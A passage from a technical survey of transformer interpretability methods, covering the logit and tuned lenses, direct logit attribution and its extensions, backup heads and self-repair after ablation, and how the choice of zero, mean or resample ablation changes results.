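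The evidence comes mostly from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the model. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed that the logit lens works much less well on models other than GPT-2. On a sample text, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

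They also found that the logit lens systematically favors some tokens. They averaged its predictions over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

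Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The logit lens in effect sets the output of all remaining layers to zero, but those layers may add a substantial vector on average, which the model has learned to rely on. The directions that carry information also drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix *A* and a constant vector *b* for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*A* *h* + *b*)

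Here *h* is the residual stream after that layer. They kept the model fixed and trained *A* and *b* to make the lens's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. In the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth. They also found the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's residual stream. These directions tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output too.

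Later work has qualified this success. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the tuned lens mostly reads very common words from early layers, while the logit lens mostly reads words outside the thousand most common. It tested whether the common words were only a product of the lens's training, and concluded that they reflect information in the early layers. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, argues that a lens trained to match the final output can hide intermediate steps. For example, if the model must work out a country before naming its capital, the lens may show the capital at a layer where the model has only worked out the country.

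The tuned lens is not always better than the logit lens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B at which adding a vector to the residual stream would change the answer most. The logit lens chose the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five families of tasks, and the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, adding the vector at the tuned lens's chosen layer produced 8% of the effect it had at the best layer. The paper's explanation is that the added vector acts along the unembedding's directions, which the logit lens measures. In a Qwen model, however, the tuned lens corrected a false reading at the last layer.

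*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens uses the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change in the residual stream on the final residual stream at the same and later positions, instead of a matrix trained to match the output. The logit lens is the special case in which later layers pass every change on unaltered. Even with the Jacobian lens, readings from roughly the first third of the model were noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

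Even in these cases, DLA correctly scores one term of the final sum. But a low score for an early component is weak evidence about its importance, and a high score may only mean that its output happens to align with *u*. Replacing *u* · *c* with *u* · (*A* *c*) adds an estimate of what later layers usually do with the output, so the result no longer measures only the direct effect. It also has the lens's weaknesses, and a single matrix can't capture a later MLP whose response depends on the context.

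### A stronger test of direct contributions

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* makes a strong recent case for DLA. Its method, LOCOS, looks for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the question and the relevant passage share few or no words. It splits a head's contribution to the answer by where the head got it. For each earlier position *j*,

φ(*j*) = *u* · (attention weight on *j* × vector that the head copies from *j*)

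The sum of φ(*j*) over all positions is the head's ordinary DLA without the divisor. LOCOS instead sums φ over the relevant passage and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. The final score is the average of this difference over all answer tokens in the test texts.

The study illustrates the calculation with made-up numbers for a 12-token passage in a text of 3,000 tokens. The passage contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens. Subtracting 0.23 from 4.7 gives a contrast of about 4.5. Ordinary DLA would give this head 63.0, over 90% of which comes from text unrelated to the question. The subtraction cancels any contribution that a head draws evenly from all positions, such as a general preference for common words.

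The researchers applied LOCOS to six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, disabled the top-ranked heads, and scored the models' answers to 800 new questions by their overlap with the correct answers. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the heads chosen by the strongest older method, which ranks heads by whether they attend to the token that the model then writes, lowered it only to 0.292. Disabling random heads never lowered it below 0.358. Without the LOCOS heads, the model still recalled well-known facts and did simple arithmetic at near-normal levels, so it had not lost its abilities in general.

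Part of this success comes from the contrast between positions rather than from DLA. When the researchers applied the same contrast to attention weights alone, disabling the top 50 heads of Qwen3-8B left a score of 0.148. In Qwen3-32B, the score was 0.346 with the attention version and 0.077 with LOCOS. The two versions did about equally well on two other models. On Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 or more heads did more damage when they came from the attention version's ranking. Including what each head writes therefore made the ranking more reliable across models, but didn't improve it for every model.

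The researchers also tested the objection that their main result is circular because disabling heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to lower it. They disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as making contributions to the answer's logit as large as those of the heads in the main result, but mostly from outside the relevant passage. The models answered about as well as they did with random heads disabled. This suggests that the size of a head's direct contribution is a poor guide to its importance unless one also knows where the contribution comes from.

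The control has weaknesses, however. A head also gets a negative score if it reads the relevant passage and pushes against the answer, and removing such a head shouldn't make the model do worse. The bottom 50 published scores are all negative, but a few large positive scores dominate the distribution, so the scores don't show that the two groups are equally strong.

The way the researchers disabled heads may matter even more. They replaced each head's query, the vector that determines what it attends to, with an average (one appendix describes setting it to zero instead), rather than replacing the head's output. By their account, this spreads the head's attention roughly evenly over the text. A retrieval head can't work that way, but a head that gathers its contribution from all over the text may work almost as before. Disabling the bottom 50 heads could therefore have seemed harmless partly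 because it left much of their output in place. Replacing the outputs would be a fairer comparison.

LOCOS is also better at finding useful groups of heads than at judging single ones. The researchers compared it with activation patching in two models. They copied one head's output at a time from a run with the relevant passage into a run where the passage was missing or scrambled. The two methods' top ten heads shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS chose several heads in layer 0 that patching did not. The researchers say that later layers may never pass on what these heads write, or that other heads may compensate when only one is changed. L0H2 in GELU-4L is an example of the first possibility.

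The researchers also tried the tuned lens in place of the plain unembedding on Gemma-3-27B. This added two heads from layer 11 to the top of the ranking, and the rest of the top heads were still concentrated in the later layers. Disabling only a few heads still did more damage when they were chosen with the plain unembedding.

### Following contributions through the model

Another way to repair DLA is to trace each contribution to a logit back to the words of the prompt that produced it. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that begins like LOCOS, by splitting what the heads add to the logit according to the position they read from. But partway through the model, the vector at a position no longer represents only the word there, because earlier heads have mixed in information from other words.

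Their method, ALTI-Logit, estimates this mixture layer by layer and divides the credit accordingly. Suppose two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and the word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first and a quarter of the vector at the second. The method then credits "upon" with 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Each word's total is the sum of its credit over all layers. When one head writes something and a later head erases it, their contributions can cancel in this total if the method traces both to the same word. The method doesn't trace what the MLP layers add, so it can't capture erasure by an MLP in this way.

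Ferrando and colleagues tested whether ALTI-Logit gives a high rank to the words that determine the correct prediction. When a model must predict "has" or "have", for example, that word is the verb's subject. They ran such tests on several kinds of grammatical agreement and on the IOI task, in GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models. ALTI-Logit ranked the evidence higher than did methods that delete words from the prompt or measure the model's sensitivity to each word. A simpler version that ignored mixing did about as well, except when the evidence was far from the prediction. However, the test assumes that the model relies on the same evidence as a grammarian, and a model can predict the right verb for another reason. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using the method for debugging, alongside other tools.

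Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace credit through both heads and MLP layers. Their method, Unpack, starts with the DLA score of every component at the final position. It divides a head's score among the positions the head read from, and then among the earlier components that influenced where the head attended or what it copied. It divides an MLP layer's score among its neurons, and then among the components that activated them. It repeats this until all the credit has reached the words of the prompt. In the IOI circuit, credit can thus pass from the name movers back through the S-inhibition heads and the induction heads to the previous-token heads, which DLA misses.

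Chen and colleagues tested six ways of dividing credit on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. The versions that followed only the information a head uses to recognise relevant positions gave the correct name the most credit on 1% to 21% of prompts. Those that also followed what the head was looking for and what it copied gave it the most credit on 51% to 97%. Much of the remaining difference came from an artificial start token that absorbed credit in some versions. The results therefore depend heavily on the version used, and Chen and colleagues chose the one for their later experiments after seeing these results.

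Giving credit to "Mary" is an easy test because the model copies that name. A harder test measures how much each "John" contributes to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary". In the chosen version, the first "John" received 22.2% of all positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In matched prompts with three different names, a name in the second position received 23.9% when it was the target and 8.7% when the target was another name. The repetition thus removed nearly all the support that the second "John" would normally give itself, which is consistent with the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. The first "John" also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models that Chen and colleagues tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

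Unpack also recovered three known links in the circuit, including the one from the previous-token heads to the induction heads. In each case, the expected earlier heads appeared in at least 95% of the traces and usually ranked among the top three. Chen and colleagues computed these rankings using only the type of connection that Wang and colleagues had reported. They acknowledge that total credit tends to be higher for MLP layers and early heads because so many paths run through them, which would make an unknown circuit harder to find. They report that knockout experiments support the scores Unpack uses to compare earlier components, but they tested the full traces only on the IOI task. A trace also describes a single run of the model, so it can't be used to predict how the answer would change if a traced head were removed.

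## How later layers compensate for an ablated head

When researchers ablate the three name movers in GPT-2 small, the rest of the model makes up for nearly all of their lost contribution. Researchers have since measured this compensation in many models but disagree about its cause. Later heads may take over the work of the ablated ones, or components that normally lower the answer's logit may lower it less once the ablated heads no longer raise it.

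### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by ablating the name movers and then repeating their search for heads that directly influence the logits. Eight heads that had done little to raise the logit of "Mary" in the normal run now raised it. The two negative name movers still lowered it, but by less than before.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how the contributions shift between heads when the name movers' outputs are set to zero. On new IOI prompts, it computed every head's DLA for the correct name minus its DLA for the repeated name, before and after the ablation.

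| | Normal run | Name movers zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Actual logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The heads' scores don't add up to the last row because other parts of the model also contribute.)

The backup heads roughly triple their contribution after the ablation, which the paper describes as a hand-off from the name movers. But the other 133 heads gained slightly more in total than the backup heads did. They include the two negative name movers, and the paper doesn't report how much of the gain came from these two heads. The backup heads were also active before the ablation, contributing 0.57 in the normal run.

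Separate ablations underestimate the combined effect of such a group. When the researchers removed the name movers and the backup heads together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that stop just before a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the model's top prediction. They ablated whole attention and MLP layers instead of single heads, replacing each layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

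McGrath and colleagues compared the damage from ablating each layer with the layer's direct logit attribution (DLA) score. The two measures were poorly correlated in all but the late layers. To find out why, they recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 raised the right answer's logit much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when it lost one. Some late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the top prediction, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

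McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in all later layers for each prompt and ablated layer. The compensation was most predictable for attention layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures predictability, not how much of the lost logit was restored. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of it. An ablation score for such a layer would therefore be less than a third of its direct effect.

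The Hydra effect in the narrow sense, where one attention layer takes over from another, mattered most after ablations of earlier layers. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLP layers that reduced their opposition.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained in *Copy Suppression* how an attention head can reduce its opposition to a token in the same way. They studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, and found that it does much the same job on ordinary text. When earlier layers favor a token that is already in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. This keeps the model from giving repeated words too much probability.

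In the IOI task, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream at the last position. Head 10.7 reads this emerging prediction, attends to the "Mary" in the first clause and lowers the name's logit. The head attends to "Mary" more strongly when the name movers promote it more strongly, so ablating them weakens the suppression.

The negative name movers erase part of what the name movers write, so ablating the name movers lowers the logit for "Mary" by less than they contributed, even if no other head starts to promote "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to the two negative name movers. The rest comes from other sources, such as the backup heads.

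### Single heads on ordinary text

The IOI and factual prompts are narrow tasks, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore tested single heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its own training data, resample-ablated one head at a time, and followed the logit of the correct next token. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

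If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. On these tokens, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of models of several sizes and families. The self-repair was partial on average, so ablation still caused a small but noticeable loss.

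Some heads in Pythia-410M showed clear self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Head 20.14 has a significant direct effect on some tokens, but that effect had no clear relation to the loss from ablation. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original direct effect, so the model's prediction improved without the head. The final normalisation can cause this because removing a head often amplifies everything else in the residual stream, whereas a backup that only replaced the missing output would not.

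Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for about 30%, but they are inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. In some places it is 30% of the self-repair, and in their detailed account it is 30% of the head's direct effect. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a self-repair of 0.3, normalisation contributes 0.09 under the first definition and 0.15, or half of the repair, under the second. They also had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw values were too extreme to average. They treat the figure as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise measurement.

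Part of the remaining repair came from a small number of neurons in the last MLP layer. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 of Llama-7B on the tokens where it mattered most, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in that layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, most such neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit in the normal run, and lowered it less after the ablation.

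However, these neurons were chosen after the ablation because their changes helped the most. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer changed their contribution noticeably and that many of the changes cancelled out, so the changes in the most helpful neurons alone can add up to more than the total repair. The most helpful neurons also varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair, so a researcher can't find one fixed set of repair neurons to disable.

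Partial repair is less of a problem for researchers who only want to know which heads belong to a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head tends to stand out even if ablation understates its effect by half. Borderline heads are more likely to be misclassified, especially if some are repaired more than others.

### Ablating again after the main heads are gone

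*Conditional Co-Ablation* presents a general method for finding backup heads. The method ablates each candidate head twice, first in the normal model and then after removing a chosen set of main heads, such as the name movers. The candidate's score is the increase in the size of its effect on the model's next-token probabilities. A perfect backup would have no effect the first time and a large one the second.

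On the IOI task, the researchers used AUC to measure how well the method identifies the eight known backup heads. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the normal model | 0.603 |
| Best of the standard methods applied to the normal model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
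| Growth between the two ablations | 0.941 |

The comparison between the two ablations matters because a head can have a large effect after the name movers are removed simply because it always has one. The result is still less exact than 0.941 may suggest, since only four of the eight known backup heads are among the method's top eight.

The researchers also tested whether any serious damage to the model would make the same heads look important. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer, damage to the task and size of the shift in the model's output. Using these sets in place of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backup heads therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

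Freezing the normalisation divisors raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. The known backup heads kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero.

One objection is that the test is partly circular. Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by removing the name movers, so a method that also removes them has an advantage. The researchers therefore built a second list without removing any heads. Its five heads attend to the correct name and copy names but have a small direct effect in the normal run. Three of the five were known backup heads, and the method recovered this list with an AUC of 0.983.

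This check also weakens one of the paper's main arguments. The researchers prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to a useless head until the main heads are ablated, but real backup heads aren't perfectly dormant. Ranking the heads in the normal model by how strongly they attend from the last word to the correct name gave an AUC of 0.96 on the original list. Someone who already knows what a name mover looks like can therefore find its backups without ablation, so the double ablation is more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

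To test whether the backup heads cause the repair, the researchers ablated the name movers while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. Holding eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method lowered it by 1.36, even though none of them was a known backup. The known backup heads thus contribute to the repair, but so do other heads.

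The evidence from outside the IOI task is weaker. The method's ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four types of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also can't measure how much of the repair comes from reduced opposition. A head that opposes the name movers less once they are ablated tends to have a smaller effect in the second ablation, so it gets a negative score.

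### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is opposition already present in the intact model. Their main evidence is that, in the experiment on true and false statements, later units responded roughly in proportion to a change in an earlier signal. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. One or two "core" neurons per model carried between 53% and 57% of the verdict, measured as the lead of the correct answer ("true" or "false") over the wrong one.

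To compare different interventions on a core neuron, Ahmad and colleagues place them all on one scale. Let *a* be the neuron's value on the current statement and *a′* its value on the partner. If a researcher sets the neuron to a value *v*, the dose is

dose = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ, where *m* = (*a* + *a′*) / 2 and Δ = *a′* − *a*

The normal value has a dose of +1, the partner's value has a dose of −1, and the midpoint between them has a dose of 0. At 0, the neuron no longer favors either verdict. Within this range, the contribution of a later unit to the verdict is approximately

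contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core neuron is neutral, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core neuron's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight. They measure a unit's contribution by replacing its value with the one it would have on the partner statement, in the same altered model, and recording how far the verdict falls. This method measures a total effect, so their figures are not DLA scores.

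Suppose a core neuron has a value of 3 on true statements and 0 on false ones, and a later unit has an own contribution of −0.3 and a γ of −0.9. On a true statement, the formulas give these results:

| Value of the core neuron | Dose | Later unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (normal run) | +1 | −1.2 |
| 1.5 (mean ablation) | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −1 | +0.6 |

The later unit appears to oppose the right answer less strongly under mean ablation and to act as a backup that supports it under zero ablation, although it follows the same straight line in both cases. The neuron represents "false" with a value of zero, so setting it to zero on a true statement reverses its signal instead of removing it. On a false statement, the same ablation would have no effect.

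Zero ablation is neutral only if the midpoint between the neuron's two values is zero, which Ahmad and colleagues found to be rare for neurons specialized in a task. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference texts contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can be far from neutral for a single pair. If the neuron's values are 2.0 and 1.6 and its overall average is 1.5, the dose is 2 × (1.8 − 1.5) / (−0.4) = −1.5, which is beyond a full reversal. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the size of the dose under mean ablation reached 5.1. Resample ablation with a replacement from the same task is about equally likely to preserve the signal or reverse it. On a true statement, a replacement from another true statement leaves the signal almost unchanged, while one from a false statement reverses it.

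The straight line is only an approximation. The curvature was small, but curves fitted to the same three doses predicted two further doses about six times better than the lines did, with errors weighted by their statistical precision. The responses usually level off beyond a full reversal, so the formula is unreliable for the more extreme doses that some ablations produce.

### The dose test on the IOI task

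Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and identified the heads. They paired each IOI prompt with a copy in which the two names were swapped. They moved the outputs of two name mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9, in steps from their normal values towards their values on the paired prompt. At a dose of −1, these heads promote the wrong name as strongly as they normally promote the right one.

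Ten heads of interest lie in the two layers after these name movers. Seven of them responded roughly linearly, all with a negative γ. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the largest γ in magnitude, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. The third name mover, 10.0, also had a negative γ, so it promotes the right name less when the other two promote it more.

Of the three remaining heads, 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response. The third, negative name mover 11.10, responded nonlinearly. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was reacting mainly to 10.7, which was also changing. When they moved 10.7 along with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became almost linear, and its γ went from −0.07 to −0.27. This supports their explanation, but also shows that a head's γ depends on which other heads the researcher controls.

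They also compared the γ values with the model's weights. Heads whose attention depends more strongly on what the name movers write had larger responses (rank correlation 0.82). The weights that determine what a head copies showed no such relation. This fits copy suppression, where the name movers' output changes where the head attends, but ten heads are a small sample. Leaving the normal run out of the fit also changes which heads count as following the line. Two of the ten drop out, and a head in an earlier layer, which the name movers' output can't reach, seems to respond.

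### Backups that engage and opponents that push less

A small ablation effect is compatible with either kind of compensation, but they differ in what the compensating component does before and after the ablation:

| | Backup that engages | Opponent that pushes less |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the normal run | near zero or slightly positive | negative |
| Contribution after the ablation | clearly positive | closer to zero |
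| Effect of ablating this component too | larger than in the normal run | smaller than in the normal run |

Both occur by this standard. The late MLP layers in the Chinchilla model, the two negative name movers, and a neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B from the experiment on true and false statements are opponents. According to its fitted line, the neuron reduces the lead of a correct "true" by 2.9 in the normal run and by 1.8 when the core neurons are neutral. The eight backup heads in the IOI circuit belong in the other column because together they favor the right name before the ablation and favor it three times as strongly afterwards.

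Ahmad and colleagues describe the reported backup in the IOI circuit as the release of an existing opposition, but their formula doesn't require this. A negative γ means that a unit contributes less to the answer when the core signal is stronger, and such a unit can still support the answer. For example, a backup head with an own contribution of 0.20 and a γ of −0.13 would contribute 0.07 in the normal run and 0.20 once the name movers are neutral. Their definition would class this head as a counterweight, although others would call it a backup. Their results include a unit of this kind, a neuron in layer 20 of Llama-3-8B with an own contribution of +0.006 and a γ of −0.004, which slightly supports the correct verdict in the normal run.

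The main disagreement is over whether a backup head switches on after a failure or responds all the time. If it switches on, small losses should have no effect on its contribution, which should then jump once the loss is large enough. If it always responds, its contribution should grow steadily with the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* contains a test of this, although the paper uses it for another purpose. The test scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measured how much further the logit difference fell when a backup head was also ablated. That additional drop rose almost linearly, averaging 0.047 at first and then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

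This favors a permanent response, at least for the average of the eight heads. But eight switches with different thresholds could also produce a smooth average, and the paper doesn't give the steps for each head.

Head 10.6 is a possible exception. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as a typical backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the researchers zeroed the name movers. Yet it was one of two heads that showed no measurable response in the dose experiment. The third name mover can't explain the difference, since it is in the same layer as 10.6 and can't affect that head's output. However, one experiment measured a direct effect and the other a total effect.

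They also removed different information. Changing the dose affects only what differs between the two prompts in a pair. At a dose of 0, the name movers no longer favor either name, but their outputs still contain whatever they normally write on both prompts, which might include a sign that some name has been copied. Zero ablation also removes this shared output. A backup that responds to the absence of any copied name could therefore stay unchanged at every dose but engage after zero ablation.

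Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that barely responds in the normal model and becomes active only after an ablation. Researchers could settle the question for the IOI circuit by scaling down the name movers' whole outputs in small steps and recording each backup head's contribution separately. Without such a test, the best-supported reading is that several later components always respond to the name movers, some by opposing them and others by contributing less themselves.

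### Why models compensate

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some values inside the model to zero. A model trained this way does better if it doesn't depend on any one component. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the hypothesis. It shows that dropout isn't necessary for compensation, but dropout could still have encouraged the backup heads in GPT-2.

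This compensation is puzzling because components don't normally fail when a model is in use, so protecting against failures seems to waste capacity. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break a component. The rest of the model would then benefit from being robust, as it would if trained with dropout. They call this a conjecture and offer no evidence for it.

Compensation may be a side effect of mechanisms that serve other purposes. Copy suppression makes the intact model's predictions less overconfident, and the same behavior softens the effect of an ablation. The final normalisation has a similar side effect. Rushing and Nanda warn that other examples of compensation may also be accidents of putting a model into a state that no real text would produce.

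Rushing and Nanda discuss an explanation they call iterative inference for backups that promote the right answer. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer changes it in a way that tends to improve it. Several heads can do the same job, such as copying a name. The first head to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done, which makes the later heads less active. If a researcher removes the first head, that signal is missing, so a later head does the job.

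Rushing and Nanda found some support for this in the IOI circuit. On ordinary text, the backup heads sometimes copy names even without any ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that contribute less when they receive their own output as input. For example, the direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium fell when the researchers added three times the head's output to the residual stream it reads.

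The explanation doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda report informally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, perhaps because their work is needed on almost every text and the model has dedicated heads for it. Circuits that depend on a fixed sequence of steps are also hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer refines the same running prediction. For instance, the S-inhibition heads must act before the name movers can attend to the right name.

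## What the removed output is replaced with

Every ablation replaces the output it removes with something else, and the choice of replacement can change the result. As the dose account showed, the same later unit can look like a weakened opponent under mean ablation and a backup under zero ablation. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation measure different things about a head, so researchers have to decide what they want to measure before they can say which score is right.

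### The average and the variation

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a head's output on a prompt *x* as a sum of two parts:

output(*x*) = average + variation(*x*)

A component's output on a prompt can be split into its average over a reference set of prompts and its variation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps the average and removes the variation. Resample ablation keeps the average but uses the variation from another prompt. Optimal ablation replaces the whole output with a tuned constant, which may be far from the average.

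For example, suppose the right answer is "Mary" on half the prompts and "John" on the other half. A head adds 1.5 to the lead of "Mary" over "John" when "Mary" is right and 0.5 when "John" is right. On average, it adds 1.0 in favor of "Mary", and on each prompt it differs from that average by 0.5 in favor of the right name. If nothing else in the model responds, replacing the head's output changes the right name's lead as follows.

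| Replacement | "Mary" is right | "John" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Mean | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output from a prompt with the other answer | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Only mean ablation isolates the 0.5 that the head contributes by telling the prompts apart. Zero ablation also removes the head's fixed preference for "Mary", so a researcher who tested only prompts with the answer "Mary" would overstate this contribution threefold. Substituting the head's output from a prompt with the other answer reverses the contribution instead of removing it, which doubles the measured effect.

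### The off-distribution objection

The usual objection to zero ablation is that it removes a head's average output along with the variation around it. Later layers always receive that average during training and can come to depend on it as a constant, so removing it can put the model in a state it never met in training. The resulting damage may then reflect how later layers react to an unfamiliar input rather than how much they used the head's information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider mean and resample ablation more principled because both keep the model closer to its usual activations.

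A milder form of the same objection applies to mean ablation, because the average can be a vector that the head never writes. Suppose a head writes 0 on nine prompts out of ten and 10 on the tenth, and a later neuron activates whenever it receives more than 0.5. The average is 1, so mean ablation activates the neuron on all ten prompts, whereas zero ablation would leave nine of them unaffected.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that criticizing a replacement as "off-distribution" is too imprecise. A neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to one part of a model creates a combination of values that never occurs in a normal run. Even resample ablation does this, because it puts a real output into the wrong context. Many such combinations may be harmless because later components respond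 to the old and new values in the same way. But a replacement can mislead the model without creating any unusual state if it makes one prompt look like another.

Training a model with dropout would make zeros a familiar sign that a part is missing. Li and Janson point out that such training changes the model under study and encourages redundancy, which makes the model's computations harder to locate.

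### A worked case in Gemma-2-2B

A small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, shows how much the results of zero and mean ablation can differ. The experiment, described in a forum post, used a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream after layer 12. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions, or "features", in this case 100 from a dictionary of about 16,000.

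The author then ran the model on 2,000 artificial sequences in which a token A is followed by B and later appears again, so the model should predict B next. One feature was much more active on these sequences than on control sequences. On ordinary text, it was active in phrases that repeat a word, such as "Tier 3 and Tier 4 merchants". To find the attention head that drives this feature, the author ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and measured how the feature's activity changed. For mean ablation, each head's output was replaced with its average over the same sequences.

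| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| L12H3 | −57% | +7% |
| L12H0 | −19% | +4% |
| L12H6 | −12% | +1% |
| L12H2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that L12H3 drives the feature, but mean ablation suggests that no single head does. The author had started writing up the first result as a simple circuit, but now attributes it to the unfamiliar state created by zeroing a head's output.

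L12H3 could still drive the feature despite these results. Every sequence contained a repeated token. If the head signals "this token is a repeat" on all of them, that signal is part of its average output, and mean ablation may leave much of it in place. Replacing the head's output with an average from sequences without a repeat would help to determine whether it does drive the feature.

The two methods sometimes agree in this model. Ablating L12H6 reduced another feature, which seems to respond to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both methods.

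The experiment covers one layer of one model, with one dictionary size and no resample ablation. The author reports that the qualitative finding held when the dictionary was trained from three different random seeds, but the percentages come from a single run. The forum post also wasn't peer reviewed, so it is better evidence that such reversals can happen than that they are common.

### The defence of zero ablation

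Park and colleagues defend zero ablation for a different purpose, which is to learn how benchmark scores change when a group of heads is switched off completely. The heads they studied become active in a model's circuits only after training in step-by-step reasoning. Zero ablation also removes the heads' average output, and for this purpose that loss is part of the test.

Park and colleagues also found mean ablation hard to apply, because mathematics problems differ so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that no reference set obviously fits them. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they mean-ablated five reasoning heads and, separately, five heads specific to the circuits of the original model. Both ablations lowered the score on American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems from about 60 to about 50, so the method hardly distinguished the two groups.

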